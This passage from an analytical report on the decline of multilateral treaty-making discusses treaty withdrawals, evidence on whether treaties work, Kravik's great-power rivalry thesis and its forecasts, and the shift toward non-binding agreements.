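The series leaves out treaties that have no organisation attached, so it omits the exits from the landmine and cluster munitions treaties and the American departure from the Paris Agreement. Two other datasets do count treaties. In *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bang-Jensen found more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, with peaks during decolonisation and at the end of the Cold War. The countries most inclined to leave treaties included Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are also among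 the most committed to international cooperation. An exit is therefore not always a sign of hostility. Some of these states left old labour conventions that restricted women's work because they had come to see such rules as discriminatory.

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* covers only multilateral treaties, from 1945 to 2010. States ratified them 74,255 times and withdrew 1,430 times, or about two withdrawals for every hundred ratifications. In 572 of the withdrawals, one state left while the others stayed bound. Other withdrawals were coordinated, as when the members of the Warsaw Pact dissolved it together.

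Neither count covers recent years, but Schmidt's figures allow a rough comparison. Schmidt identified 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty unilaterally. Only nine of these, over 66 years, involved security treaties. Since 2020 there have been at least four such exits from security treaties. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights in 2020, Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2023, and the first exits from the cluster munitions and landmine conventions came in 2025. The numbers are small, and Schmidt's categories may not match these cases exactly. Still, exits from arms treaties seem to have become more frequent, even if exits in general have not.

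States that remain in a treaty may also stop cooperating. The Global Observatory's *Participation in the Multilateral System Has Held Steady over the Past Decade* (2024) describes an index of 45 indicators for 2013 to 2023. Participation held steady or rose in every area except trade, while performance fell in all five areas: peace and security, human rights, climate, health and trade. The performance score partly reflects how bad the world's problems are, since a new war lowers it whatever the UN does. But the results fit a pattern in which governments keep participating and achieve less. The historian Armitage's *Treaties in Danger?* (2021) reviewed the famous repudiations of the late 2010s and concluded that the vast majority of treaties remained secure, which is probably still true of their legal status.

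When a state leaves a treaty, its former partners become slightly less likely to join other treaties to which it belongs. Schmidt compared these former partners with similar states that had never been in the abandoned treaty. Over the seven years after an exit, the former partners ratified 7.9 per cent fewer of the treaties to which the departing state already belonged, while the other states did not change their behaviour. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368, a loss unlikely to deter a government that is considering leaving an arms treaty.

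Organisations usually survive when a member leaves, although losing a founding member raises the risk of collapse. The remaining members may even find it easier to agree. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the World Health Organization's 2025 pandemic agreement might have been impossible if the United States had stayed in the negotiations. If so, the US departure helped make the treaty possible but also reduced its coverage.

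### What treaties change

The broadest attempt to measure treaties' effects is a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many earlier studies, that Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2022. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman writes that the team spent ten years on the work, searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that had measured the impact of treaties among more than two countries.

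The main result was that treaties on trade and finance had measurable effects in the intended direction, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did not. Poirier and Hoffman, two of the team, add in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that two of the largest social benefits, less child labour and easier migration to new member countries, were associated with a trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

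The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. It has 196 parties, but the studies associated it with worse human rights practices, no improvement in health and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them.

The team also compared design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only feature that made a detectable difference; complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made none. The team's published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, confirms that the researchers planned this test in advance rather than searching for any feature that happened to work.

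However, the evidence on enforcement is thin. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did 2 of the 5 environmental ones and none of the other 28. The finding that enforcement works outside trade and finance therefore rests on two environmental treaties. There is no direct evidence about enforcement in security treaties, because none in the sample had an enforcement mechanism.

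Treaties negotiated in smaller groups appeared to do better, perhaps because negotiators at large conferences weaken a text to satisfy everyone. Another possible explanation, which Poirier offered in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, is that the members of a small group already think alike. If so, negotiating in a smaller group would do little to help parties who disagree.

The timing of the effects was also odd. They were largest when states signed, much smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that the process of negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal obligation does. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change their policies.

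The study's title, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, overstates its evidence. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", and a treaty that has been insufficiently studied may still have worked. Near-universal treaties are especially hard to study, because almost no countries remain outside them for comparison.

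The gap between trade and everything else could also partly reflect differences in the amount of data, depending on how well the team corrected for sample size. To combine results as different as trade flows and torture, the team converted them to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. The same 0.1 improvement in an outcome gives a Z-statistic of 2 if the standard error is 0.05, but 10 if it is 0.01. Larger datasets usually give smaller standard errors, and trade economists have very large datasets.

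### The selection problem

A deeper problem for nearly all research on treaties is that states choose which ones to join, and they tend to join those they would have obeyed anyway. If 50 of 100 states have already decided to give up a weapon, and only those 50 join a treaty against it, every member will comply and most non-members will not, even though the treaty changed no state's behaviour.

This kind of selection makes treaties look better than they are. It could explain some of the success of trade agreements, since governments often sign them with countries they are already trading more with. Selection can also have the opposite effect. If governments with poor records join human rights treaties to improve their image, the treaties will look useless or harmful even if they do some good.

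The best-known dispute over whether treaties change how states behave concerns the International Monetary Fund. Its members can accept a duty to keep payments for trade free from restrictions. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries which accepted the duty did restrict payments less. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that this was mostly because the countries that accepted the duty were already less likely to restrict payments, not because the duty constrained them.

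*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) concedes that selection bias is a problem but rejects von Stein's conclusion. A treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of screening does not disprove constraint. A government that already intends to comply may find it harder to change course after ratifying. The article also criticizes von Stein's statistical method for relying on strong assumptions and finds that selection bias explains little of the gap between the two sets of results.

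The logical point seems right, but it does not show how large the constraint is. Researchers can partly remedy this by comparing changes over time, as Schmidt did for withdrawals, instead of simply comparing members with non-members. Even then, a government may join a treaty and change its behaviour for the same reason, such as an election. Researchers cannot assign treaties at random, so some doubt will always remain.

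### The Chemical Weapons Convention

For a few treaties, the physical evidence of success is better than the statistical evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest example from the 1990s of a treaty that controls a technology through inspection. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Members must declare any stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. The inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, also visit civilian chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses.

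Eight states declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia had some 40,000 tonnes and the United States almost 28,000. Both countries missed the original 2007 deadline for destroying their stockpiles and the extended deadline of 2012. Russia finished in 2017. The United States destroyed the world's last declared chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023.

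The selection problem applies here too. In 1985 Congress ordered most American chemical weapons destroyed, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts. They might have destroyed a large part of their stocks without a multilateral treaty. But the Chemical Weapons Convention required them to destroy everything and gave other countries a way to check that they had. It also revealed stocks that outsiders had not been sure existed. India had publicly denied having chemical weapons, but after joining it declared about 1,000 tonnes, which it finished destroying in 2009.

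Inspectors have had much less success with states that cheat. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on opposition-held towns in 2017 and 2018. The other members imposed only a mild penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021.

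Russia declared its chemical weapons destroyed in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In 2024 the OPCW found tear gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention bans as a weapon of war, in samples that Ukraine had collected at the front.

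The convention allows any member that suspects another of cheating to demand an inspection at short notice, anywhere on the other's territory. No government did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

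## Rivalry between the great powers as an explanation

Treaty-making may have declined because the United States, China and Russia no longer agree on new rules, and because a treaty without them often achieves little. Kravik made this case in 2021. He ran the section of Norway's foreign ministry that deals with treaty law and the law of the sea, and had been a vice-president of the Sixth Committee, the UN General Assembly's legal committee.

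### Kravik's argument

Other scholars had suggested that governments were tired of treaties. Kravik replies that governments still want them, since they keep trying to make them. India circulated a draft convention on international terrorism in 2000, and the Sixth Committee was still discussing it twenty years later. Latin American and Caribbean countries wanted a convention on state responsibility, the rules on when a country answers for breaking international law. Neither proposal became a treaty.

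Kravik thinks the main obstacle is that the great powers will not accept new binding rules. They cannot always prevent a treaty, but they can make it much less useful by staying out. The main users and producers of cluster munitions, which held around 90 per cent of the world's stockpile, took no part in negotiating the 2008 ban.

Kravik traces this unwillingness to a shift in power. The United States and its allies used to support many global treaties, but they have become more sceptical of them because, as their relative power declines, they can no longer count on a text that reflects their preferences. The other traditional powers have also lost influence to rising and middle-sized countries, and no country can easily control a negotiation with many strong participants. Kravik concludes that treaties with real regulatory effect will be rare until the competition ends or settles into a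 new kind of cooperation.

Rivalry between the great powers explains little in three of Kravik's own cases. The dispute over a terrorism convention is mainly about whether it should cover armed groups fighting in a war. Many Muslim-majority countries want to exempt such groups if they obey the laws of war, and the United States and the European Union object. The opponents of a convention on state responsibility included Canada, New Zealand and the Nordic countries, which feared that a conference would upset a carefully balanced draft and produce a treaty that few states ratified. Most of the governments that spoke about a proposed treaty on crimes by UN staff thought binding rules premature or unnecessary.

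### Powers united against a rule and powers divided over it

The great powers mostly agree that they do not want new rules in the law of armed conflict. They resisted binding rules on detention in civil wars and stayed away from the talks on banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

Russia and China seek new binding rules for cyberspace because they think the present system benefits the United States and its allies, which prefer to apply existing law. The two sides also disagree about space weapons. In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, and the United States dismissed it as a ploy to gain a military advantage. Kravik doubts that Russia and China would ever accept such limits unless the United States did too.

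Rivalry explains the great powers' division over cyberspace much better than it explains their shared opposition to new laws of war. Kravik suggests that mistrust is a cause of the shared opposition too. That may be true, but accepting it makes the theory hard to test, because both agreement and disagreement between the powers would then count as evidence of rivalry.

A simpler explanation is that countries with large armed forces dislike limits on those forces. In the late 1990s, relations between Washington and Moscow were far better than they are now, yet the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the landmine convention, and none of them has ratified the Rome Statute. If the current rivalry ended, all three would probably still resist new rules on detention.

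### The Cold War as a test

Great-power rivalry did not prevent treaty-making during the Cold War. Between 1963 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the partial test ban, the Outer Space Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1980, a year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, states adopted a convention restricting conventional weapons that cause excessive injury or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The total number of new UN treaties hardly changed from the 1950s to the 1980s.

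The timing of the decline is also a problem for the theory. Pauwelyn and colleagues found that the number of new treaties nearly halved in the 2000s, before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and the American trade war with China began in 2018. Much of that first fall came from the shift to protocols in environmental law. Rivalry better explains why the numbers kept falling after 2010.

Kravik concedes that great-power rivalry does not seem stronger now than it was in the decades after 1945. He therefore thinks something else changed, probably the distribution of power. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the main terms of a security treaty and expect many allies to follow, but no two governments can do that today.

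This explanation is more convincing than rivalry alone, but it also fits the 2000s poorly, because American power relative to other countries was probably close to its peak when the decline began.

Rival powers may also have less to gain from the treaties proposed today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their nuclear weapons while most other members promised never to acquire any. Few current proposals would suit rival powers so well, perhaps because governments have already made the most attractive deals.

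Procedure cannot fully explain the lack of new treaties either. The UN committee on outer space works by consensus, and under that rule it helped create five treaties between 1967 and 1979 but none since. One change since then is that the United States came to oppose new legal limits on its access to space.

### The Central Arctic Ocean agreement

A more recent treaty shows that rival powers can still agree. The central Arctic Ocean lies beyond any country's waters, and ice long kept fishing fleets out. In 2010 Norway, Russia, the United States, Canada and Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands) began talks on fishing there. In July 2015, sixteen months after Russia annexed Crimea, they issued a joint declaration against unregulated fishing. They then invited China, the European Union, Iceland, Japan and South Korea to negotiate a binding agreement with them.

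Talks on a fisheries treaty for the central Arctic Ocean ended in 2017, and the treaty opened for signature in 2018. It temporarily bans unregulated commercial fishing in the high seas there. Russia, China and the United States all joined.

The conditions were unusually good. Commercial fishing had not begun, so nobody had to give up an existing catch, and the ban was not permanent. The group was also small. Other countries can join only by invitation, after showing a "real interest", so Kravik hesitates to call the agreement a multilateral treaty in the classical sense. The Outer Space Treaty had a similar advantage because it came two years before anyone landed on the Moon. Rivals seem more willing to accept limits on an activity before any of them depends on it.

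### Kravik's forecasts and what happened

Kravik made several predictions that events have since tested.

| Subject | Forecast in 2021 | Position in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine life in the high seas | A treaty is almost certain soon | Adopted in 2023 and in force since January 2026 | Right |
| Cybercrime | A treaty would attract few states beyond those that voted for talks | Adopted in 2024; 71 states and the EU signed at the opening | Mostly wrong |
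| Crimes against humanity | Consensus to negotiate is unlikely | Negotiations due in 2028 and 2029 | Wrong |
| Deep-sea mining rules | Adoption is realistic within a few years | Still under negotiation | Wrong so far |

Several of his gloomier forecasts have held. The UN list of April 2026 contained no general convention on terrorism or on state responsibility, and no new space treaty.

The United States and the European Union had objected to opening talks on a UN cybercrime treaty, so Kravik expected the treaty to appeal mainly to the 79 states that had voted for the talks. But the United Nations reports that 71 states and the European Union signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. *Seventy Countries Sign the UN Cybercrime Convention* (Zagaris 2025) lists Britain, China, Russia, Brazil and Nigeria among them. According to Global Initiative, which studies organised crime, the signatories included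 Iran, North Korea and other friends of Russia and China, as well as many of their adversaries.

The United States did not sign the UN Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi. The State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it "continues to review the treaty". The convention is open for signature until 31 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*.

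Signing also commits a government to much less than ratifying. The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Azerbaijan ratified in April 2026. Some governments want to be bound by only part of the text. Qatar has excluded three articles it considers contrary to Islamic law and its own values, according to Verdragenbank.

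The Council of Europe opened the older cybercrime convention for signature in Budapest in 2001. Western governments wanted to extend it worldwide instead of writing a new treaty. It has kept growing and had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Kravik was right that the two camps preferred different treaties, but many countries were willing to sign both.

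Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture and deportation committed as part of a large-scale attack on civilians. Unlike genocide and torture, they have no treaty of their own. In 2019 the International Law Commission sent the General Assembly a draft of one, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel raised objections. The Sixth Committee, which normally decides by consensus, postponed the matter in 2019 and again in 2020. Kravik saw little chance of agreement.

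By 2024 the United States had changed its position. The US Mission to the UN told the committee that it was time to open negotiations and that the United States was co-sponsoring the resolution to do so. Russia proposed amendments that would have derailed the plan, but it withdrew them on the last day and then dissociated itself from the decision. The committee adopted the resolution by consensus. The Associated Press's *Key UN committee adopts resolution paving the way for a first-ever treaty* (2024) reports that Mexico and Gambia led the sponsors and that 96 other countries backed them. Those 98 countries were a majority of the UN's members, so Russia would probably have lost a vote.

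The United Nations resolution mandates a conference to "conclude a legally binding instrument", with three weeks of talks in 2028 and three more in 2029.

Russia has since turned to procedural challenges. At the first preparatory session, in January 2026, it challenged the choice of an Irish chair within five minutes. It then joined China and Egypt in disputing how many officers the committee should have. The officers matter because they will preside in April 2027, when the committee takes up the conference's rules, including how to make decisions if consensus fails. Three Eastern European candidates competed for two posts. Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* (2026) reports that Ukraine's candidate won 126 votes in the secret ballot, Slovenia's won 112 and Russia's won 74, short of the 83 required.

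China has taken part while insisting on national sovereignty. Its envoy warned that the participation of non-governmental organisations must not become a pretext for interference (Viet Nam News, *Combating crimes against humanity must comply with UN Charter, int'l law*, 2026). The American position has become uncertain again. Kimball told the other delegations that the United States was still considering its views and would not debate the draft (*Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, 2025).

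*In Ergänzung zu Rom* (Wetzel 2026) reports that more than 80 countries and groups of countries spoke when the committee returned to the subject in October 2026. A treaty in 2029 is possible but far from certain.

**Deep-sea mining.** The seabed beyond national waters contains nickel, copper, cobalt and other valuable metals. Under the Law of the Sea Convention these minerals are the common heritage of humankind, and the International Seabed Authority controls access to them. It has rules for exploration but none for commercial mining. Kravik expected mining rules within a few years because every country had an interest in a scheme acceptable to all.

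Five years later the rules are still unfinished. The Authority's members met again in July 2026, and talks will continue into 2027, according to *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), from the Potsdam research institute RIFS. More than 40 governments, including Brazil, Mexico and Britain, now oppose mining until scientists know more about its environmental risks, so they have little reason to hurry rules that would allow it.

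The United States, which has never joined the convention, has begun its own process for authorising mining in international waters. *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), from the environmental group Center for Biological Diversity, calls this a test of the whole cooperative system.

### What the wrong forecasts show

Kravik was too pessimistic about cybercrime and crimes against humanity and too optimistic about seabed mining, so the law of the sea looks less exceptional than it did in 2021.

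He also treated the positions of governments as more fixed than they were. The United States had doubts about a convention on crimes against humanity in 2019, sponsored the negotiations in 2024 and was undecided in 2025. Domestic politics explains such reversals better than a slow shift in power does. The presidency changed hands twice in those six years, but the distribution of world power did not swing back and forth.

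Opposition from a great power also did less to prevent negotiations than Kravik expected. Once a majority can open talks anyway, a reluctant government may do better by taking part and trying to shape the text. Kravik describes this pressure in the law of the sea, but Western governments seem to have faced something similar over cybercrime, and Russia over crimes against humanity.

The wrong forecasts do not refute Kravik's central claim, however, which is about treaties with real regulatory effect. China belongs to the high seas agreement, but the United States and Russia do not. Russia and China signed the cybercrime convention without the United States. Nobody yet knows which of the three would join a convention on crimes against humanity. So far, Kravik's theory has been better at predicting which countries will join a treaty than whether others will negotiate one.

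### Why the law of the sea kept producing treaties

Kravik gives three reasons why the law of the sea continued to develop: governments broadly accept its basic rules, it spreads rights and duties fairly evenly, and its negotiators have avoided forums where every decision needs consensus.

Even countries that compete at sea usually do so within the law. Governments now compete for remote islands that once seemed worthless because, under the 1982 convention, an island can give its owner rights over a large area of surrounding water. In 2008 the five Arctic coastal states, including Russia and the United States, promised to settle overlapping claims under the law of the sea. That commitment helped make the fisheries agreement possible.

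Seabed mining is now straining this commitment. Two mining contractors have taken the Seabed Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in the first case of its kind, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) explains. The contractors are using the convention's own court, as Kravik would expect, but American licensing bypasses the convention's system.

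The even spread of rights over the ocean gives small countries unusual influence. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea let coastal states control fishing and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from shore, which reduced the high seas by about a third. Some small island states now control very large areas of ocean. They negotiate in blocs, and a treaty among them can have practical effects even if the largest countries stay out. A ban on cluster munitions lacks this advantage, because countries without the weapons cannot make up for the absence of those that have them.

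Governments also gain from many maritime rules. A country that wants to protect its own fish stocks needs foreign fleets to fish responsibly, and a treaty can help ensure that they do. Armies at war, by contrast, tend to see the law of armed conflict mainly as a set of restrictions. Kravik adds that some recent sea treaties are fairly technical and therefore easier to negotiate, though the high seas agreement was not.

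The evidence that requiring consensus hinders agreement is mixed. The possibility of a vote helped the high seas agreement, but the 2009 agreement on inspecting foreign fishing vessels passed by consensus only three years after a UN conference recommended it. The United States, Russia and China all contributed constructively to those talks. The mining rules may better illustrate the danger of requiring consensus, since the 1982 convention requires the Seabed Authority's council to adopt them that way.

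## Existing treaties and non-binding agreements as substitutes

The number of new treaties began to fall around 2000, when the great powers were on better terms than they are now. One possible reason is that governments already had treaties on most large subjects, a situation lawyers call saturation. Pauwelyn and colleagues think saturation explains some of the slowdown, because governments can often take new problems to bodies that older treaties set up.

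A count of new treaties leaves out the guidelines and decisions that governments adopt under existing ones. Governments put the 2003 tobacco convention into practice largely through non-binding guidelines, and its conference of the parties had adopted seven sets by 2014. The parties to the 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste have approved a large body of technical guidelines, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol have taken hundreds of decisions on policy, science and compliance.

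Saturation would explain why the number of new treaties fell so much more than the number of additions to old ones in the 2000s, but not why additions fell too. Pauwelyn and colleagues also wrote in 2014 that recent breakthroughs had come only where no treaty existed, as with the arms trade. They cited the search for a successor to the Kyoto Protocol as an example of the difficulty elsewhere, but governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. The high seas agreement and the cybercrime convention also came in fields that already had treaties, so existing law is an obstacle that negotiators can overcome.

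The proposed Global Pact for the Environment fits the theory better. Its supporters wanted a treaty that would put all international environmental law into one framework and recognise a human right to a healthy environment. Governments meeting in Nairobi in May 2019 agreed only to prepare a political declaration by 2022, as World Politics Review reported. Many environmental treaties were already in force, so reluctant governments probably saw little to gain from another.

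### Fewer treaties as a sign of success

In *Treaty Stasis* (2014), the State Department lawyer Brian Israel, writing in a personal capacity, argued that a pause in treaty-making can mean that the existing treaties work. Negotiators risk little by trying to make the first treaty on a subject, but reopening a treaty with many members is dangerous. Governments may hold up a small technical change to renegotiate something else, and those that reject the change stay under the old rules.

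The 1967 Outer Space Treaty had 103 parties in 2014. An amendment would have taken effect once 52 of them accepted it, but only for those that did. The other 51 could have stayed under the unamended treaty, much as the 2012 revision of the International Telecommunication Regulations left countries under different versions of the rules.

A successful treaty also makes new ones less necessary, because governments can apply its general principles to new activities by simpler means. In the 1970s, governments disagreed about satellites that observe other countries. The UN General Assembly settled the dispute in 1986 by unanimously adopting non-binding principles. Space agencies later built on these principles when they agreed, again without a treaty, to use their satellites to help with disasters.

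Israel says the argument does not apply where governments want to change the basic rules rather than fill in details, or where a treaty is already easy to update. Israel also acknowledges that governments may avoid a treaty that would otherwise be the best choice because they are unlikely to win approval for it at home.

Space is a less favourable example than it first seems, because governments may have stopped making space treaties after the last one failed rather than because the earlier ones succeeded. The Moon Agreement of 1979 had only 13 parties in 2014, and none of the most active spacefaring countries had joined. Israel observes that the countries most comfortable without new treaties are those that rely most on the existing ones, since they have the most to lose from instability. But these are often powerful countries, which can also expect to get their way where the rules are vague.

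### The space debris guidelines

Kravik calls the idea of saturation "somewhat exaggerated", because many failed attempts at treaties concerned subjects where the law has clear gaps. One of Kravik's examples is space debris, which includes dead satellites, used rocket stages and fragments that can wreck working spacecraft.

In 1993 the UN General Assembly called space debris a concern for all nations and asked its outer space committee to treat it as a priority. Many experts wanted binding rules, but the committee produced voluntary guidelines in 2007. Kravik reports that specialists widely consider them inadequate, mainly because they are not binding. The guidelines tell states to avoid destroying satellites deliberately, but Russia blew up one of its own in a missile test in November 2021, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track.

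Israel's paper also discusses debris, but concentrates on removing it. It argues that existing treaties already settle who owns a dead satellite and who is liable if a removal goes wrong, so the country that owns it and the country that can remove it need only make a deal with each other. This is convincing for a large object with a known owner, but much less so for preventing debris, since each country bears the burden of its own precautions while all of them share the benefit. Liability rules also don't help much with small fragments that nobody can trace. Kravik seems right that the law has a gap here, although a treaty without Russia would not have prevented the 2021 test.

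Governments often disagree about whether existing treaties leave a gap, as they did over the high seas. Saturation can therefore be an argument that reluctant governments use against new treaties, as well as a cause of the decline in treaty-making.

### Regulators, private bodies and rules that keep changing

Pauwelyn and colleagues consider other changes more fundamental than saturation. Central banks, competition authorities and other regulators now deal directly with their counterparts abroad. Many of them cannot legally sign a treaty, so they use informal lawmaking, which is Pauwelyn and colleagues' term for cooperation outside traditional international organisations, between officials other than diplomats, or through texts that are not treaties. The number of non-governmental organisations has also grown by nearly 10 per cent a year since 1990, compared with 3 per cent for formal intergovernmental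 organisations.

Technical rules also need constant revision, which is slow if every change requires a new round of ratification. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, updates its standards for banks by releasing new versions. The International Organization for Standardization had fewer than 10,000 standards in 2000 and more than 19,000 about twelve years later. In finance and on the internet, informal rules came first, and governments have rarely discussed replacing them with treaties.

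Such informal rules can be precise and widely obeyed. A greater worry than weakness is that the people they affect may have had no say in them. Researchers disagree about where this is leading. Karlsrud and Faude's *The institutional dynamics of global governance in hard times* contrasts an "innovation thesis", that global governance is adapting to new conditions, with a "decline thesis", that it is slipping back towards great-power politics.

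Pauwelyn and colleagues admit that it is hard to prove which cause matters most. Their explanation works well for bank capital and the registration of medicines, where specialists in different countries want similar things. It explains little about weapons, where governments have kept control and disagree about the aims.

Some governments have told officials to avoid treaties where possible. *The Stagnation of International Law* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2012) quotes German rules from 2009 that require a ministry to check first whether a treaty is *unabweisbar* (unavoidable) or whether something less formal would do. Under Canada's narrower 2011 policy, non-binding texts were often preferable for routine or technical matters within a department's existing responsibilities, provided that nothing in them needed legal force. Neither instruction would stop a government from negotiating a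 major treaty it wanted. They probably mainly affect the many small agreements that ministries make each year.

### The US Senate

A country can fail to ratify a treaty that its diplomats have agreed on. In the United States, many treaties never reach the two-thirds vote they need in the Senate. They go first to the Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman decides whether and when to hold hearings, and they can stay there for years. Buys recounts how Jesse Helms, chairman from 1995 to 2001, used this power to stall agreements such as the nuclear test ban and the convention on discrimination against women. The Senate still had 22 treaties pending in 2014 that presidents had recommended between 1961 and 2009.

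The US Senate voted on the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in December 2012. The vote was 61 to 38 in favor, five votes short of the two-thirds majority needed. Opponents argued that American law was already sufficient and that officials of international bodies, whom American voters cannot remove, should not make American law. These objections are in tension, since a convention that required little more than existing law would have changed little.

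Senators can limit a treaty's effect by attaching reservations or statements of how they interpret it. The United States did this with 11 to 12 per cent of the multilateral treaties it joined in the 1960s and 1970s and with 34 per cent in the 2000s. It joined fewer treaties all the same. The president's party makes a modest difference: by Buys's totals for 1961 to 2009, the country joined about nine multilateral treaties a year under Democrats and seven under Republicans. (The article itself attaches the two averages to the wrong parties.)

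US presidents now send the Senate very few treaties. They can also make executive agreements, which bind the country under international law but do not need a two-thirds Senate vote. These agreements rest on an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own powers. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) gives figures for treaties and executive agreements, including bilateral ones.

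| President | Treaties sent to the Senate | Executive agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | About 23 a year | 257 a year |
| George W. Bush | About 12 a year | 230 a year |
| Obama | About 5 a year | 148 a year |
| Trump, first term | 5 in three and a half years | 68 to 108 a year |
| Biden, to the end of 2022 | 3 in two years | 62 to 75 a year |

The executive agreement figures for Trump and Biden come from a different source and may not be fully comparable, but executive agreements clearly declined along with treaties. This is hard to explain by the Senate's two-thirds rule alone, which should have led to more executive agreements as treaties declined.

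### Non-binding agreements in American practice

A president can make a non-binding agreement on almost any subject without asking Congress. In 2015 a congressman asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty. Kerry replied that getting one through the Senate had become "physically impossible". For the same reason, American negotiators insisted that the Paris Agreement say developed countries "should", not "shall", take on emissions targets. But the next president can abandon such an agreement just as easily, as Trump did with the Iran deal in 2018.

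The United States government kept no central record of its non-binding agreements, so for a long time nobody knew how many it had made. Bradley and colleagues filed freedom-of-information requests with 23 agencies and sued three that were slow to respond. They gathered more than 800 joint statements, which leaders issue after meetings, and more than 2,400 formal agreements from 34 agencies. The Defense Department was involved in 540 of the formal agreements, the Energy Department in 318 and the State Department in 252. Cooperation between regulators was covered in 57 per cent and information exchange in 53 per cent, with many covering both.

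Many of the formal agreements look like treaties. About 65 per cent have a clause on termination or withdrawal, and 24 per cent mention settling disputes. Forty-five per cent use the word "shall", which suggests a legal duty and which the State Department advises officials to avoid. Bradley and colleagues warn that the two sides may misunderstand what they have promised if a text does not expressly say that it is non-binding.

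These agreements are poor evidence that non-binding texts have replaced multilateral treaties. Many cover routine business that would never have become a global treaty, such as a memorandum with Canada on preventing alcohol and tobacco smuggling. Growth in their number is also hard to measure because agencies' older records are less complete. But a few deal with subjects on which governments might once have tried to write a treaty, including the 2020 Artemis Accords on space exploration and the 2021 deal on taxing multinational companies. Governments' declarations on AI also deal with such a subject.

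Governments have reasons besides Congress for choosing non-binding agreements. Regulators in Canada, Australia and India often cannot sign binding agreements, so a binding text would have to go to a higher level and could take years. The US Environmental Protection Agency prefers to avoid legal commitments in case it loses the money to carry them out. Governments still want a binding text when they doubt the other side's commitment. In talks that led to a nuclear arms treaty in the early 2000s, George W. Bush proposed a non-binding agreement, but Vladimir Putin insisted on a treaty, partly to make sure the United States was committed.

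Since September 2023, the US government has had to report significant non-binding agreements to Congress and publish them. The law exempts agreements made under the authorities of the Defense Department, which has more non-binding agreements in the database than any other agency.

### The International Law Commission

Kravik writes that the International Law Commission has increasingly recommended non-binding forms for its work since the early 2000s, because the Sixth Committee no longer agreed to turn drafts into treaties. In 2018 the Commission finished conclusions on how to identify customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as law. In 2021 it finished a guide to applying treaties provisionally, before they enter into force, and the General Assembly welcomed the guide (United Nations, 2022).

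The choice of subjects probably explains part of this change. Judges and government lawyers can use a guide to customary law immediately, while a treaty on the same questions would bind only the states that joined it. Courts now use the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility as a standard reference, although the articles have not become a treaty.

The Commission still drafts some treaties. Its drafts are the basis for the planned treaty on crimes against humanity and for one on protecting people in disasters, which governments agreed in 2024 to negotiate. In 2023 the Commission also began to study non-binding agreements. States could not agree on a name for them, according to the Russian research centre ICLRC, and debated whether to use "agreements", "instruments", "acts" or "arrangements".

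### When a voluntary text leads to a treaty

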